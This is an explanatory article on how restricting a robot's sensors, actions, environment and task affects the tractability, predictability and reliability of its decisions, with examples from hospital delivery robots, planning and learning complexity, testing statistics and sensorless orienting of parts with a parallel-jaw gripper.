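# Restricting a robot's inputs and actions to make its decisions reliable

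## What can be restricted in a robot, and why designers do it

In robot design, restriction means deliberately limiting what a robot senses, what it can do, where it works or what job it has. Industrial arms have depended on it since the second half of the twentieth century. A welding robot, for example, works in a plant that engineers lay out around it, on parts that arrive at set places and times. Driverless cars, delivery robots and humanoids work in less orderly places and meet combinations of events that nobody listed beforehand. Designers restrict these robots too, but less completely. Restriction makes a robot's decisions easier to compute, predict and test, but the robot fails or has to stop when it meets something its designers left out.

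### The loop

A robot works in a loop, whose stages Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, call see, think and act. Put more exactly, the robot and its surroundings are at each moment in some state, which is everything about them that matters to what happens next. The sensors turn part of that state into an observation. A policy, a rule that programmers write or that a computer learns from data, turns the observation into an action. The robot can pick only from its action space, the set of all actions it can choose from. The action changes the state, and the loop starts again. With s for the state, o for the observation, a for the action and π for the policy:

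o = h(s),  a = π(o),  s′ = f(s, a, w)

Here h stands for the sensors, s′ for the new state, f for how the world responds, and w for events the robot doesn't cause, such as a nurse opening a door. Many robots also remember earlier observations, and π then takes those as input too.

*Automatic couriers revolutionize material transport at U.S. hospitals* (1998) describes two robots, Reggie and Rosie, at Danbury Hospital in Connecticut, which had pilot-tested the model, HelpMate, in 1991. The robots carried meal trays to the nurses' stations by day and moved items for central supply at night. For a robot like this, the state includes its position, the trays, the battery charge, the doors, a wet patch on the floor and every person nearby. Its observation might be a list of distances to the nearest surface in each direction, which would not show the wet patch or a patient about to step out of a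 side room. A simple policy would be to stop if anything is within a metre ahead and otherwise keep moving along the right-hand wall of the corridor.

### Four places to cut

A designer who restricts the environment narrows s and w. The hospital can keep parked beds out of one corridor, or hold its fire doors open at mealtimes. It can also give the robot priority on a lift. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (Siwek and Świetlicka, 2026) reproduces a photograph of a robot at Danbury waiting by service lifts marked "Robot Has Priority". Putting instruments into the building is related to this but not quite the same. University of Waterloo's *System created for autonomous robot helpers in busy hospitals* (2026) describes ceiling-mounted nodes with cameras and laser rangefinders, and a remote computer that uses them to steer robots around people. This moves part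 of the sensing from the robot to the ceiling but leaves the corridor as crowded as before.

Designers can restrict a robot's inputs so that its policy uses less information. The corridor robot in *Autonomous Multi-Robot Infrastructure for AI-Enabled Healthcare Delivery and Diagnostics* (2025) follows lines on the floor between patient rooms in a mock hospital, and it needs little more than the position of the line to steer. At a Volvo truck plant, six robots carry mufflers 150 metres to the assembly line, up to 130 times a day, among pedestrians and manually driven vehicles. According to *Infrastructure-based Autonomous Mobile Robots for Internal Logistics* (2025), the engineers removed expensive sensors and computers from the robots and hung cameras from the ceiling instead. This made each robot simpler, but the system as a whole still collects a lot of information, because the cameras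 cover the entire area where the robots drive.

The Volvo robots also have restricted actions, because a fleet manager assigns them paths on a predefined road network. For hospitals, Siwek and Świetlicka distinguish guided vehicles, which may keep to prescribed routes, from autonomous mobile robots, which may alter their local path around an obstacle. A guided robot carrying trays stops behind a parked bed and waits for someone to move the bed. If the robot can alter its local path, it goes around the bed, but its designers then have to make sure the detour is safe for a patient with a drip stand.

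Designers can also restrict the robot's task, which makes the robot simpler partly by leaving work to the people around it. The tray robot only carries trays, so people have to load them and hand them to patients. This work can be considerable. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (Siwek and Świetlicka, 2026) models hospital deliveries in which a worker walks to the robot, loads it and spends about two more minutes on coordination. At the destination, a worker has to come and receive the goods. Staff must also clean the robot after it has carried specimens or instruments.

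Some of these limits are fixed before the robot runs: the sensors on its body, the routes in its map, the list of things it will carry. Others take effect during operation and depend on the situation at that moment. The dispatch controller in Siwek and Świetlicka's work decides, request by request, whether a robot may take a job. It checks whether staff are free to help, how much time remains before the deadline, and how busy the lifts, the human job queue and the service stations are. It also holds part of the fleet in reserve. An emergency stop is a cruder run-time limit, since it overrides whatever motion the robot had planned. The two kinds of limit interact. *But where are you going?* points out that designers may have to add further constraints to a robot's navigation to keep it from setting off its own safety system by accident. Engineers can examine a fixed limit before anyone meets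 the robot, but a run-time limit also depends on the accuracy of the readings that trigger it.

### Tractable, predictable, reliable

Designers restrict robots for three easily confused reasons: tractability, predictability and reliability. A decision problem is tractable if a computer can find a good decision in the time available. A robot is predictable if people can foresee what it will decide. It is reliable if it succeeds nearly every time within stated conditions.

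A robot can have one of these properties without the others. A learned policy may take only a few milliseconds to produce an action that its developers would not have guessed, so the decision is tractable but unpredictable. Another robot might reliably deliver every tray on time but vary its route from day to day, making it unpredictable to the nurse who has to step out of its way. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) separates predictability from reliability because failure can itself be predictable.

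*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates the point with six imaginary driving systems. All six have the same average performance, 62.5%, over journeys that differ in how winding the road is and how thick the fog is. For system A, one simple curve relating success to the windingness of the road forecasts the result quite well. System B's results depend in the same way on fog, and forecasts for C and D need both features. For E and F, any pattern is hard to find, if there is one. A passenger with system A can therefore look at the map and decide to stay at home, while a passenger with system F has little basis for predicting how the trip will go. These forecasts are about whether the trip will succeed, not how the car will steer next. Both kinds of prediction are useful in a hospital, where the nurse needs to know which way the robot will move and the ward manager needs to know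 on which days lunch will be late.

A predictable robot can still do its job badly. The policy described earlier, stopping for anything within a metre, is about as predictable as a policy can be, but in a corridor full of visitors at noon, the robot will stand still while the food goes cold.

Siwek and Świetlicka simulated a deterministic dispatch controller designed so that every decision to use a robot can be traced to the observable state and explicit rules. They tested it on 33,079 recorded transport requests from the University Medical Center Freiburg, with assumed staffing, deadlines and types of goods. Adding two robots under this controller made service slightly worse than with human transporters alone. It raised the share of late or incomplete requests by 0.37 percentage points and lateness among urgent requests by 0.82 points. Each robot trip also used staff time and lift capacity,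 and clear dispatch rules did not make the trips worthwhile. Lift capacity could matter far more. In one scenario with a large human roster and no robots, raising it from two to four cut lateness from 55.11% to 3.18%.

Siwek and Świetlicka's later study, on the same requests, shows that a dispatch rule can go wrong if it ignores the help that robots need from staff. One version that did so sent urgent requests to robots while the transporters who should have met them were busy. With the same number of robot missions, it did worse than a version that took the help into account. When the researchers added a run-time limit that admitted a robot only if idle workers could serve it, calls to staff fell by half and service improved, mostly because fewer robots went out. Human transport alone still had the lowest average delay. These results come from a model of one hospital, but fieldwork points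 in a similar direction. In *Robots in organizations*, Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008) studied a single type of delivery robot in a working hospital and found that one unit welcomed it and another resented it, depending on workload and on how often it interrupted people.

### Stating the conditions

Reliability holds only within stated conditions, so someone has to state them. The car industry calls these conditions the operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) defines it as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function", a definition taken from SAE J3016, the industry's standard vocabulary for driving automation. The conditions can include weather, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. The international standards body ISO,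 in its entry for *operational design domain*, gives the example of a system that drives only on fully access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction.

A domain includes static attributes, which stay put, and dynamic attributes, which change, according to the ISO specification summarised in iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*. At level 5, the top of the industry's scale of automation, a car's domain is unlimited. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. The draft guidance to those rules, as listed by GlobalAutoRegs, covers operational design domains.

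The tray robot's domain might be the second and third floors of one building, from six in the morning to eight at night, with dry floors, corridors at least two metres wide, lifts in service, and a member of staff on the ward to take the trays. Engineers can also write these conditions in a formal language and have software monitor them during operation. The definition covers only the conditions a system is designed for, so engineers still need testing or proof to establish whether the robot succeeds under them.

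Most autonomous machines outside the car industry are also deployed within set limits. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck, Ferrando and colleagues (2026) conclude that many deployed systems are reliable only within a "carefully delimited operational envelope". Their report draws on discussions among 30 specialists who met in the Netherlands in June 2024 and worked through case studies ranging from mine-inspection drones to nuclear inspection robots. The limits may be on the environment, the functions on offer or the people a system deals with. For example, a solar-farm maintenance robot works behind a fence, and a hospital triage assistant had taken input from real clinicians but had not yet been evaluated with real patients. Farrell and colleagues regard many such limits as deliberate and appropriate because they make deployment feasible, safe and certifiable,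 but they also see a gap between working inside the envelope and coping with the full complexity of the world. Their conclusions are expert judgement, not a count of failures, but they agree with how standards bodies now write about cars.

### A simple robot or a simple world

Many engineers start by restricting the robot's surroundings. Gammelli and colleagues call the joint design of robot and workspace a hallmark of classical automation, and observe that structure in the environment can remove the need for autonomous decisions during operation. O'Reilly's *Robot SPACES*, a chapter of a programming textbook, similarly advises beginners to keep the tasks well defined, the situations simple and the physical environment under control. Early artificial intelligence researchers likewise worked on reasoning and planning in very plain settings. A reasonable argument for this approach is that if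 the model of the world is exact, a plan that works in the model also works in the room, and research on planning does not have to wait until machine vision is good enough.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejected that trade-off. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) set out nine principles and called them dogmatic. One was that things should be simple. If the interface between two components starts to become as complex as the components themselves, the design needs rethinking. Another was that "we will build no artificial environment for our robot". Brooks argued that useful robots will not work among exact geometric solids, so it is a mistake to build a special world in which the models are exact.

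The robot's controller was a stack of layers. The lowest layer only avoided contact with objects. Brooks's group debugged it thoroughly and then never altered it. The second layer made the robot wander, and the third made it head for distant places that looked reachable. A higher layer could read data from a lower one and suppress its signals, but if the higher layer produced nothing in time, the lower one kept working and the robot still avoided objects.

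*Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes robots that made decisions with little machinery. Tom and Jerry were two toy cars, each with four infrared sensors. Each sensor reported one bit, whether something was near, so a car had only sixteen possible observations. The control program fitted on one chip of 256 logic gates, and the cars could avoid obstacles, wander and follow moving objects. Another robot, Herbert, collected empty soda cans from people's desks. Its hand closed whenever something broke a light beam between the fingers, so it could also take a can that a person held out, without a separate plan for that case. Brooks based the approach on the observation that "the world is its own best model", meaning that a robot that senses often enough has less need of an internal description, which can go out of date.

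Brooks restricted his robots' inputs and tasks but refused to restrict their environment. Tom and Jerry had hardly any inputs, and their tasks were modest. He acknowledged that his side had shown less sophisticated tasks working robustly in noisy, complex places, while the other side had shown sophisticated reasoning in "rather impoverished domains". Each side, he said, hoped its results would extend to what it had left out. He also granted that simple behaviours were not guaranteed in advance to combine into the desired one.

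His objection is strong against researchers who tidy a laboratory floor and hope their results will carry over to an office. It is much weaker against a welding cell, because the robot will spend its working life in that special world. A hospital corridor lies between the two, and HelpMate's engineers treated it that way. *HelpMate Robotics, Inc*, a US government account of a project it helped to fund from 1992 to 1994, calls such places "quasi-structured environments". Doorways, windows, lifts and light fixtures stay where they are, so engineers could define them for the robot from photographs or drawings of the particular building. People and patients on trolleys were not in the drawings, so the robot had to sense them and go around them. When it met a problem it could not handle, such as finding nobody there to sign for a delivery, it asked a human supervisor for help.

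## How the number of inputs and actions affects planning, learning and testing

Brooks's toy cars had only sixteen possible observations, and with so few an engineer can count every way a robot might behave. Suppose the policy reacts only to the present observation and always gives the same response to it. It is then a table with one row for each observation and one action in each row. With O possible observations and A actions, the designer has A choices for the first row, A for the second, and so on:

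number of fixed reactive policies = A × A × … × A (O times) = A^O

Three yes/no sensors, reporting whether something is ahead, to the left or to the right, give 2^3 = 8 observations. If the robot can go forward, turn left or turn right, it has 3^8 = 6,561 possible policies. A simulator that runs one trip a second can test them all in under two hours. A real robot that needs a minute per trip would take about four and a half days. With ten yes/no sensors and four actions, there are 1,024 observations and 4^1024 policies, or about 10^616, which is too many to test one by one.

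Sensors affect the number of possible policies more than actions do, because the number of observations is the exponent. Removing one of the larger robot's four actions leaves about 10^489 policies, while removing one of its ten sensors leaves about 10^308. Memory also increases the count. If the small robot also uses its previous observation, its table grows from 8 rows to 64, and the number of policies rises from 6,561 to about 3 × 10^30. A gripper with no sensors has a single observation, and its designers choose a sequence of motions in advance.

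A short list of policies is useful only if it includes one that can perform the task. The list doesn't always have to be short, because a computer can often find a good policy without checking every one.

### Planning

The easiest case is a robot that can observe the whole state and whose designers have a model of how the world responds. Mathematicians call this a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of the states that may follow. The usual method of solution, dynamic programming, gives every state a value V(s), the total reward the robot can expect from there onwards, and repeatedly applies the rule

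V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, P is the probability of moving to the new state s′, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Once the values converge, the best action in each state is the one that gives the maximum. With 1,024 states and four actions, each pass covers 4,096 state-action pairs, and the computer never has to evaluate the 10^616 policies separately.

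Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finding the best actions in a Markov decision process is complete for the class P. This means that an ordinary computer can solve the problem in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, but adding many processors probably won't speed it up dramatically. They also showed that many processors can solve the deterministic version very fast. In that version every action has one certain result, which is roughly what engineers aim for when they keep people and loose objects out of a welding cell.

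The number of states grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary. Suppose a tray robot's model has 500 floor positions, 10 battery levels and 12 doors that may be open or shut. That makes 500 × 10 × 2^12 = 20,480,000 states. If the hospital holds all twelve doors open, 5,000 remain. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling wrote in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* that efficient methods exist in theory, but that solving large problems quickly in practice needed more study.

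Removing the robot's door sensor, unlike holding the doors open, still leaves 20 million possible states, because the doors still open and shut. But the robot can no longer tell some of those states apart. This is called partial observability, and it makes planning much harder because the best action may now depend on everything the robot has observed so far. A robot with eight possible observations can receive more than a billion sequences of observations in ten steps.

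In 1987, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning under partial observability is PSPACE-complete for a task with a limited number of steps. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and a complete problem is at least as hard as any other in its class. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis concluded that a polynomial-time method is even less likely here than for the NP-complete problems, for which nobody has found one. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, which the blog Computational Complexity (2026) covered, does not affect this result, because the 1987 proof did not rely on the hypothesis.

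*Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) explains that if the task has no limit on its number of steps, finding the best policy is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it in every case. Limiting the policy's memory makes the problem decidable, although the resulting policy may be worse than the best one overall. Limiting the policy's size helps in a similar way. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* places the search for the best small policy in NP^PP, a class inside PSPACE that is still thought to be out of reach of polynomial-time methods. These results describe the hardest cases, and a computer may solve a particular small problem in seconds.

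### Learning

When designers have no model of how the world responds, the robot or a simulator has to gather data. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, worked out how much data a simple procedure needs. A simulator puts the robot in every state, tries every action there the same number of times, and records which state follows. The computer turns these counts into estimated probabilities and runs dynamic programming on them. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, a sufficient number of samples is

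T = 68 N / ((1 − γ)^3 ε^2) × ln(12 N / δ)

where N is the number of states times the number of actions. The procedure estimates the long-run reward of every action in every state, ε is the largest error the designer will accept in any of these estimates, and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it.

Suppose for now that the small robot's eight observations are its complete state, so N = 8 × 3 = 24. Let γ be 0.9, so the greatest possible long-run reward is 10, and allow an error of up to 0.5, with a 5% chance of exceeding it. The formula then gives about 57 million samples. For the larger robot, N = 1,024 × 4 = 4,096, and the formula gives about 15.4 billion. At one sample a second, collecting them would take under two years for the small robot and nearly five centuries for the larger one. The calculation that follows is short by comparison, since 46 passes of dynamic programming are enough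 for either robot.

The larger robot has 171 times as many state-action pairs but needs 272 times as many samples because of the logarithm. Longer tasks also need more data. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the number of steps over which rewards count appreciably, from about ten to twenty, and multiplies the main term by eight for the same absolute error. If the permitted error grows in proportion to the greatest possible total reward, the term only doubles. Designers can therefore save data by breaking a long job into short ones, even without changing the sensors or actions.

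Azar and colleagues also argued that no learning method could do fundamentally better. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (Zurek and Chen, 2026) found gaps in the 2013 version of this argument. One step assumed that an estimate for one state-action pair need only use samples from that pair. But in the proof's examples, the pairs shared an unknown quantity, so samples from one pair gave information about the others.

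Zurek and Chen gave a new proof of how many samples a method needs if it fixes the number from each state-action pair in advance. Together with their sharper analysis of the simple procedure, the proof determines the required number of samples up to a constant factor. This number grows as states times actions, times a logarithm that includes both, with the same dependence on γ and ε. For methods that choose each sample based on earlier ones, an older result by Feng and colleagues gives the same proportional growth, but without the states and actions inside the logarithm.

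The proof also shows why the number of samples needed grows with the number of states and actions. Suppose a robot earns one point per step until it breaks down for good. In every working state, each action has some probability of keeping the robot going. One known action is slightly better than the rest, except in a single state where another action is better still. The learner doesn't know which state or action this is. Sampling one action in one state gives no useful information about the other state-action pairs, so the learner has to sample every pair often enough to detect a small difference in probability.

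The sample counts above are far too pessimistic as forecasts for a particular robot, because real robots usually face situations that resemble one another. A corridor at ten in the morning is much like the same corridor at eleven, and a policy that treats them alike can use data from one in the other. It still matters for design that the counts fall with fewer inputs and actions, and researchers have measured faster training after removing actions. The theory also assumes a simulator that can start the robot in any state on demand, whereas a physical robot has to drive there.

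### Testing

A designer who has chosen a policy still needs to know how often it fails. Suppose that it fails with probability p on each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The largest failure rate that would still produce such a clean run at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if a system completes n trials without failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients without complications. *Physical AI* (2026) applies the exact formula to robots. After 20 trials without failure, the upper bound is 13.9%, and after 50 it is 5.8%.

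To show that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 trips, engineers need about 30,000 trips without a failure. At the Volvo robots' top rate of 130 deliveries a day, the test would take about 231 days. If the robot fails once during the test, the engineers need about 47,000 trips in all.

A run without failures also supports a claim only about the mix of conditions tested. Suppose that 300 of the 30,000 trips were on wet floors. The bound on the failure rate for wet floors alone is then 3/300, or 1%, which is a hundred times weaker than the overall bound. If the hospital wants the overall bound to hold separately for every combination of wet or dry floors, day or night lighting, and empty, busy or crowded corridors, it needs 30,000 trips for each of twelve combinations, or 360,000 in total. At 130 trips a day, that takes more than seven and a half years. Limiting the robot to dry floors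 in daylight cuts the combinations from twelve to three.

Robot laboratories usually run far fewer trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a team at the Toyota Research Institute (TRI) that runs 50 trials on hardware and 200 in simulation for each task, policy and condition, with evaluators who don't know which policy they are watching. It criticises the team for setting these numbers without deriving them. The team warned of a "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise". Its trial counts are high for the field, but a policy that succeeds in all 50 hardware trials could still have a failure rate of one in twenty. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing between two policies with success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 independent trials per policy, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

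Researchers can reduce the number of trials they need by checking results as they come in and stopping when the answer is clear. One such method cut the number of trials in policy comparisons by up to 32%. They can also pair real trials with simulated ones. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that this cut hardware trials by up to a quarter when real and simulated results agreed closely, but not at all when they were nearly unrelated. Pairing probably helps restricted robots more, since a fixed workcell is easier to simulate accurately than a hospital ward. But trials in one fixed setup may not be independent, so the formula can greatly overstate the evidence from fifty runs with the same operator, lighting and slightly worn gripper.

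Choosing a policy by testing can also make an unreliable policy look reliable. Suppose that an engineer gives each of the 6,561 policies ten trials, and that every policy works only half the time. About six will pass all ten by luck. The engineer therefore has to test the chosen policy again, on new trials, before making any claim about its reliability. If the table has only eight rows, a person can also read all of it and check the action in each row without using statistics. Trials are still necessary to find out how the world responds to those actions.

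### When two corridors look the same

Removing a sensor doesn't necessarily bring the gains described so far, because the planning and learning results for fully observed problems depend on the number of states, which stays the same. Some states just produce the same observation once the sensor is gone. Whether that does harm depends on what the robot has to do in those states.

For example, a hospital might have two corridors. In the east corridor, the nurses' station is ten steps to the left of the lift and a dead end is ten steps to the right. In the west corridor, the two are swapped. A tray robot comes out of the lift into either corridor with equal probability, and its camera reads a sign that identifies the corridor. There are two observations and two actions, left and right, so there are 2^2 = 4 fixed reactive policies. One of them, which goes left in the east corridor and right in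 the west, always heads towards the station.

Now the designer removes the camera. The remaining sensors detect only the side walls, which look the same everywhere in both corridors. This means h(east) = h(west), so the policy has to give the same action in both. Only two policies are left, "always left" and "always right", and each leaves the robot pushing against a dead end on half its trips.

| Robot | Steps to reach the station |
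|---|---|
| Reads the sign | 10 |
| No sign, always goes left | 10 in the east corridor, never arrives in the west |
| No sign, picks a direction at random at every step | 310 on average |
| No sign, goes left, counts ten steps and turns back if it finds nothing | 20 on average |

The random robot eventually arrives, because it can't stay stuck for ever, but it spends most of its time wandering. The robot that counts steps does much better. It needs memory, though, and its best action depends on what has already happened.

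*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) showed that there is no limit to how much reward an agent can lose by confusing states that look alike. Its example has two such states and two actions. Each state has a different correct action, which earns a reward R and moves the agent to the other state. The other action loses R and leaves the agent where it is.

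With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, a policy that can see the state earns a discounted total of 10. The best fixed reactive policy earns 1 at most once and loses 1 at every later step, for a total of at best −8. Choosing between the two actions by coin toss at each step earns 0 on average. Alternating between them earns at least 8, because the policy chooses the right action at every step after at most one mistake. But alternating requires remembering the last action, so Singh and colleagues left it out of the class of policies they wanted to learn. All four totals are proportional to R, so increasing R can make the loss from confusing just two states arbitrarily large.

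Finding the best memoryless policy is also NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, as Michael Littman proved in 1994. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) restates his result (a POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process). The problem remains NP-hard even if the policy may choose actions at random. Removing a sensor can therefore turn a problem that has a fast general method into one for which nobody expects to find such a method, even though there are fewer policies to choose from. This hardly matters in the corridor example, which has only two policies to compare, but it does for a robot with hundreds of observations that each cover several states.

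Hidden states also make learning harder, so a designer can't just replace the number of states in the sample formula with the number of observations. Singh and colleagues studied Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action. If the robot sees the full state and keeps trying every action in every state, the estimates end up the same whatever policy it follows in training. With hidden states, the estimates depend on that policy, because it affects how often each hidden state lies behind a given observation. In another of their examples, a related algorithm gives two observations the same value, although only one of them reliably leads to a reward. Both are followed by the same observation, so the algorithm can't distinguish which route the robot took.

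Memory can partly make up for missing inputs. The exact method is to keep a belief, a probability for each state the robot might be in, and update it after every action and observation. In the corridors, the belief starts at 50% for each. After ten steps to the left without reaching the station, the robot can rule out the east corridor. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that this makes the problem fully observed again, but with infinitely many states, since a probability can take any value between 0 and 1. A small fixed memory takes less computation, but it also enlarges the search. One extra bit doubles the rows in the small robot's table and doubles the choices in each row, since the robot must also decide what to store. The number of policies rises from 6,561 (3^8) to about 2.8 trillion (6^16).

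Choosing some actions at random is the other partial remedy, and a little randomness may be enough. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) proves that the number of states that look alike limits how much randomness the best memoryless policy needs, whatever the rewards are. If only two corridors produce the same observation, the policy can choose a fixed action for nearly every other observation. The practical evidence is mixed. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* cites several problems in which random policies did better than fixed ones, but also experiments by Cohen and Parmentier that cast doubt on how general the advantage is. Random actions also make the robot harder to predict for a nurse who has to step out of its way.

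Designers still have to work out which sensors they can safely remove. *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* (2024) proves that no algorithm can answer this question in general. The proof concerns whether a limited number of observations can be assigned to the states so that a policy with no memory limit reaches a given level of performance. For a robot with no memory and ten candidate sensors, an engineer could in principle check all 1,024 subsets of sensors, although evaluating each one may mean solving an NP-hard problem.

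A designer who has a model of the full state can check with less work whether a sensor can be removed. The designer uses dynamic programming to find the best action in every state, then groups the states that would give the same observation without the sensor. If each group has one action that is best in all of its states, the robot can follow the same policy without the sensor and perform as well as before. In a hospital, the robot would normally be able to do without wall colour. It would still need to read the sign outside the lift, because otherwise it could not tell the corridor where it has to turn left from the one where it has to turn right.

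## Orienting parts without sensors

A robot can do without sensors if its actions bring every possible starting state to the same end state. In factories, for example, moulding and stamping machines produce parts that land at all angles, but an assembly robot further along the line needs each part at one known angle. A machine called a parts feeder turns the parts to that angle. The best-known type is the vibratory bowl, which shakes parts up a spiral track, where pins and cut-outs knock any part that lies the wrong way back into the bowl. According to *Orienting Polygonal Parts without Sensors* (Goldberg, 1993), specialists design these tracks by trial and error, and nobody can guarantee that a working track exists for a given part. Adapting a feeder to a new part can take months.

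Goldberg proposed using a gripper with two parallel jaws, a cheap and common device, and reprogramming it for each part. A computer works out a list of angles from the part's outline, and the robot closes the gripper at each angle in turn, without a camera or touch sensor. The list is the same however the part was lying at the start.

### One squeeze, then another

In a squeeze, the robot turns the gripper to a chosen angle, closes the jaws as far as they will go and opens them again. The part lies flat between the jaws and turns as they close, until one of its edges rests against a jaw. Goldberg predicts the part's final angle with the diameter function d(θ), the distance between the jaws when both just touch a part at angle θ relative to the gripper. Closing the jaws shrinks this distance, so the part turns until d reaches a local minimum.

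For a rectangle of 3 by 2 centimetres, with θ = 0° when the long sides are parallel to the jaws,

d(θ) = 3 |sin θ| + 2 |cos θ|

The jaws are 2 cm apart at 0° and 3 cm apart at 90°, and both distances are local minima. The largest distance, about 3.6 cm, is at 56.3°, when the jaws touch two opposite corners. A rectangle that starts at 50° therefore turns back to 0°, and one that starts at 60° turns forward to 90°. The squeeze function s(θ) gives the final angle for each starting angle. Its graph is a staircase because a range of starting angles leads to the same final angle.

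The plan for this rectangle has two squeezes, one with the gripper at 0° and one at 45°. All angles in the table are relative to the table top, and the first two columns are the squeeze function.

| Starting angle | After the squeeze at 0° | After the squeeze at 45° |
|---|---|---|
| −56.3° to 56.3° | 0° | 45° |
| 56.3° to 123.7° | 90° | 45° |
| 123.7° to 236.3° | 180° | 225° |
| 236.3° to 303.7° | 270° | 225° |

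The part can start at any angle, but after one squeeze only four angles remain: 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. When the gripper then turns to 45°, a part at 0° is at −45° relative to the jaws, and a part at 90° is at +45°. Both relative angles lie in the wide range that leads to 0°, so in either case the second squeeze lines up the part with the jaws, at 45°. A part at 180° or 270° ends up at 225° in the same way, and a rectangle looks the same at 225° as at 45°.

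Any second angle between 33.7° and 56.3° gives the same result, so a gripper aiming for 45° can be off by 11.3° either way. This tolerance depends on the part, and is only about one degree for a 3 by 2.9 cm rectangle. A perfect square, however, needs just one squeeze, because it looks the same at all four angles where it can end up.

### How the algorithm finds the angles

The algorithm starts with the last squeeze and works backwards:

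1. Compute the squeeze function from the coordinates of the part's corners.
2. Find the widest step of the staircase. For the rectangle it is 112.6° wide. If the part is known to lie somewhere in this range, one squeeze brings it to a single angle.
3. Find the widest range of angles that one squeeze would compress to less than the width of the range just found. For the rectangle this range is 180° wide. A squeeze leaves only two possible angles in it, 90° apart, and 90° is less than 112.6°.
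4. Repeat step 3 until it gives no further range.
5. Carry out the squeezes in the opposite order, starting with the widest range. Between squeezes, turn the gripper so that the angles that remain possible fall in the middle of the next range.

Goldberg proved that this procedure never stops before the plan is finished. Take a range of angles of width h, starting at θ. After a squeeze, its two ends are s(θ + h) − s(θ) apart. Averaged over all θ around the circle, this distance is exactly h. So either some θ gives less than h, and the algorithm can find a wider range and continue, or every θ gives exactly h, which happens only when the squeeze function repeats every h degrees, and then the plan is finished. A plan therefore exists for every part whose outline, ignoring hollows, is a polygon. Goldberg also proved that no shorter sequence of squeezes achieves the same result.

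The staircase for a part with n sides has a number of steps proportional to n, so there are about n² ranges that begin and end at the edge of a step. Sorting these ranges takes the most time, so the running time grows no faster than n² log n. Goldberg tried the program on hundreds of shapes, and it took well under a second on a workstation of the time.

He could prove only that the number of squeezes grows no faster than n², but suspected that it grows in proportion to n. Chen and Ierardi confirmed this in *The complexity of oblivious plans for orienting and distinguishing polygonal parts* (1995) by constructing plans of at most 2n − 1 squeezes, and they showed that this bound is tight. The bound also reduces the running time to O(n²), as LaValle notes in *Squeezing parts* (2020).

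For a part with 20 sides, the bound is 39 squeezes, which would be slow for one gripper. Goldberg suggested a row of fixed grippers, each doing one squeeze, so that a finished part comes out at every step. A factory could also use a shorter plan that works most of the time, with a simple filter that rejects parts at the wrong angle.

### An ambiguity that squeezing cannot remove

A two-jaw gripper turned by 180° is the same gripper. If two identical parts lie 180° apart, the jaws meet them in the same way and turn them by the same amount, so they are still 180° apart after any number of squeezes. In general,

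s(θ + T) = s(θ) + T

where T is the smallest angle after which the pattern repeats. Every squeeze plan leaves at least 360°/T possible final angles. For a part with no symmetry, T is 180° and two angles remain. For an equilateral triangle, T is 60° and six remain. Because the triangle looks the same after a third of a turn, these six amount to two visibly different positions.

The jaws also touch only the part's convex hull, the outline that a rubber band would make around it. Suppose a rectangular plate has a notch in one long side. The hull is still a rectangle, so the plan lines up the plate, but the notch may face either way. A longer plan would not help, and the robot needs a sensor or a different kind of action to make the notch face a known way.

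### What the plan assumes

The guarantee depends on nine assumptions that Goldberg lists about the part and the gripper. A factory can arrange for most of them to hold.

| Assumption | What can happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| Parts arrive one at a time | The jaws close on two parts at once, and their combined shape has a different squeeze function |
| The part is flat and rigid, with a polygonal hull | A curved, tilted or soft part settles at an angle that the plan didn't allow for |
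| The part lies between the jaws throughout | The gripper misses it or knocks it aside |
| The jaws move slowly | The part keeps moving under its own momentum |
| There is no friction between part and jaws | The part jams at a slant, wedged between two corners |
| Both jaws touch the part at the same moment | One jaw pushes first and turns the part in a way that the diameter function doesn't predict |

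The feeder doesn't separate parts from a bin, so another machine must. Goldberg suggested first shaking or tilting solid parts until they rest on a stable face. Engineers can nearly eliminate friction by mounting one jaw on a bearing that lets it slide sideways. Even when every assumption holds, the plan fixes only the part's angle, and the part may still lie anywhere along the jaws.

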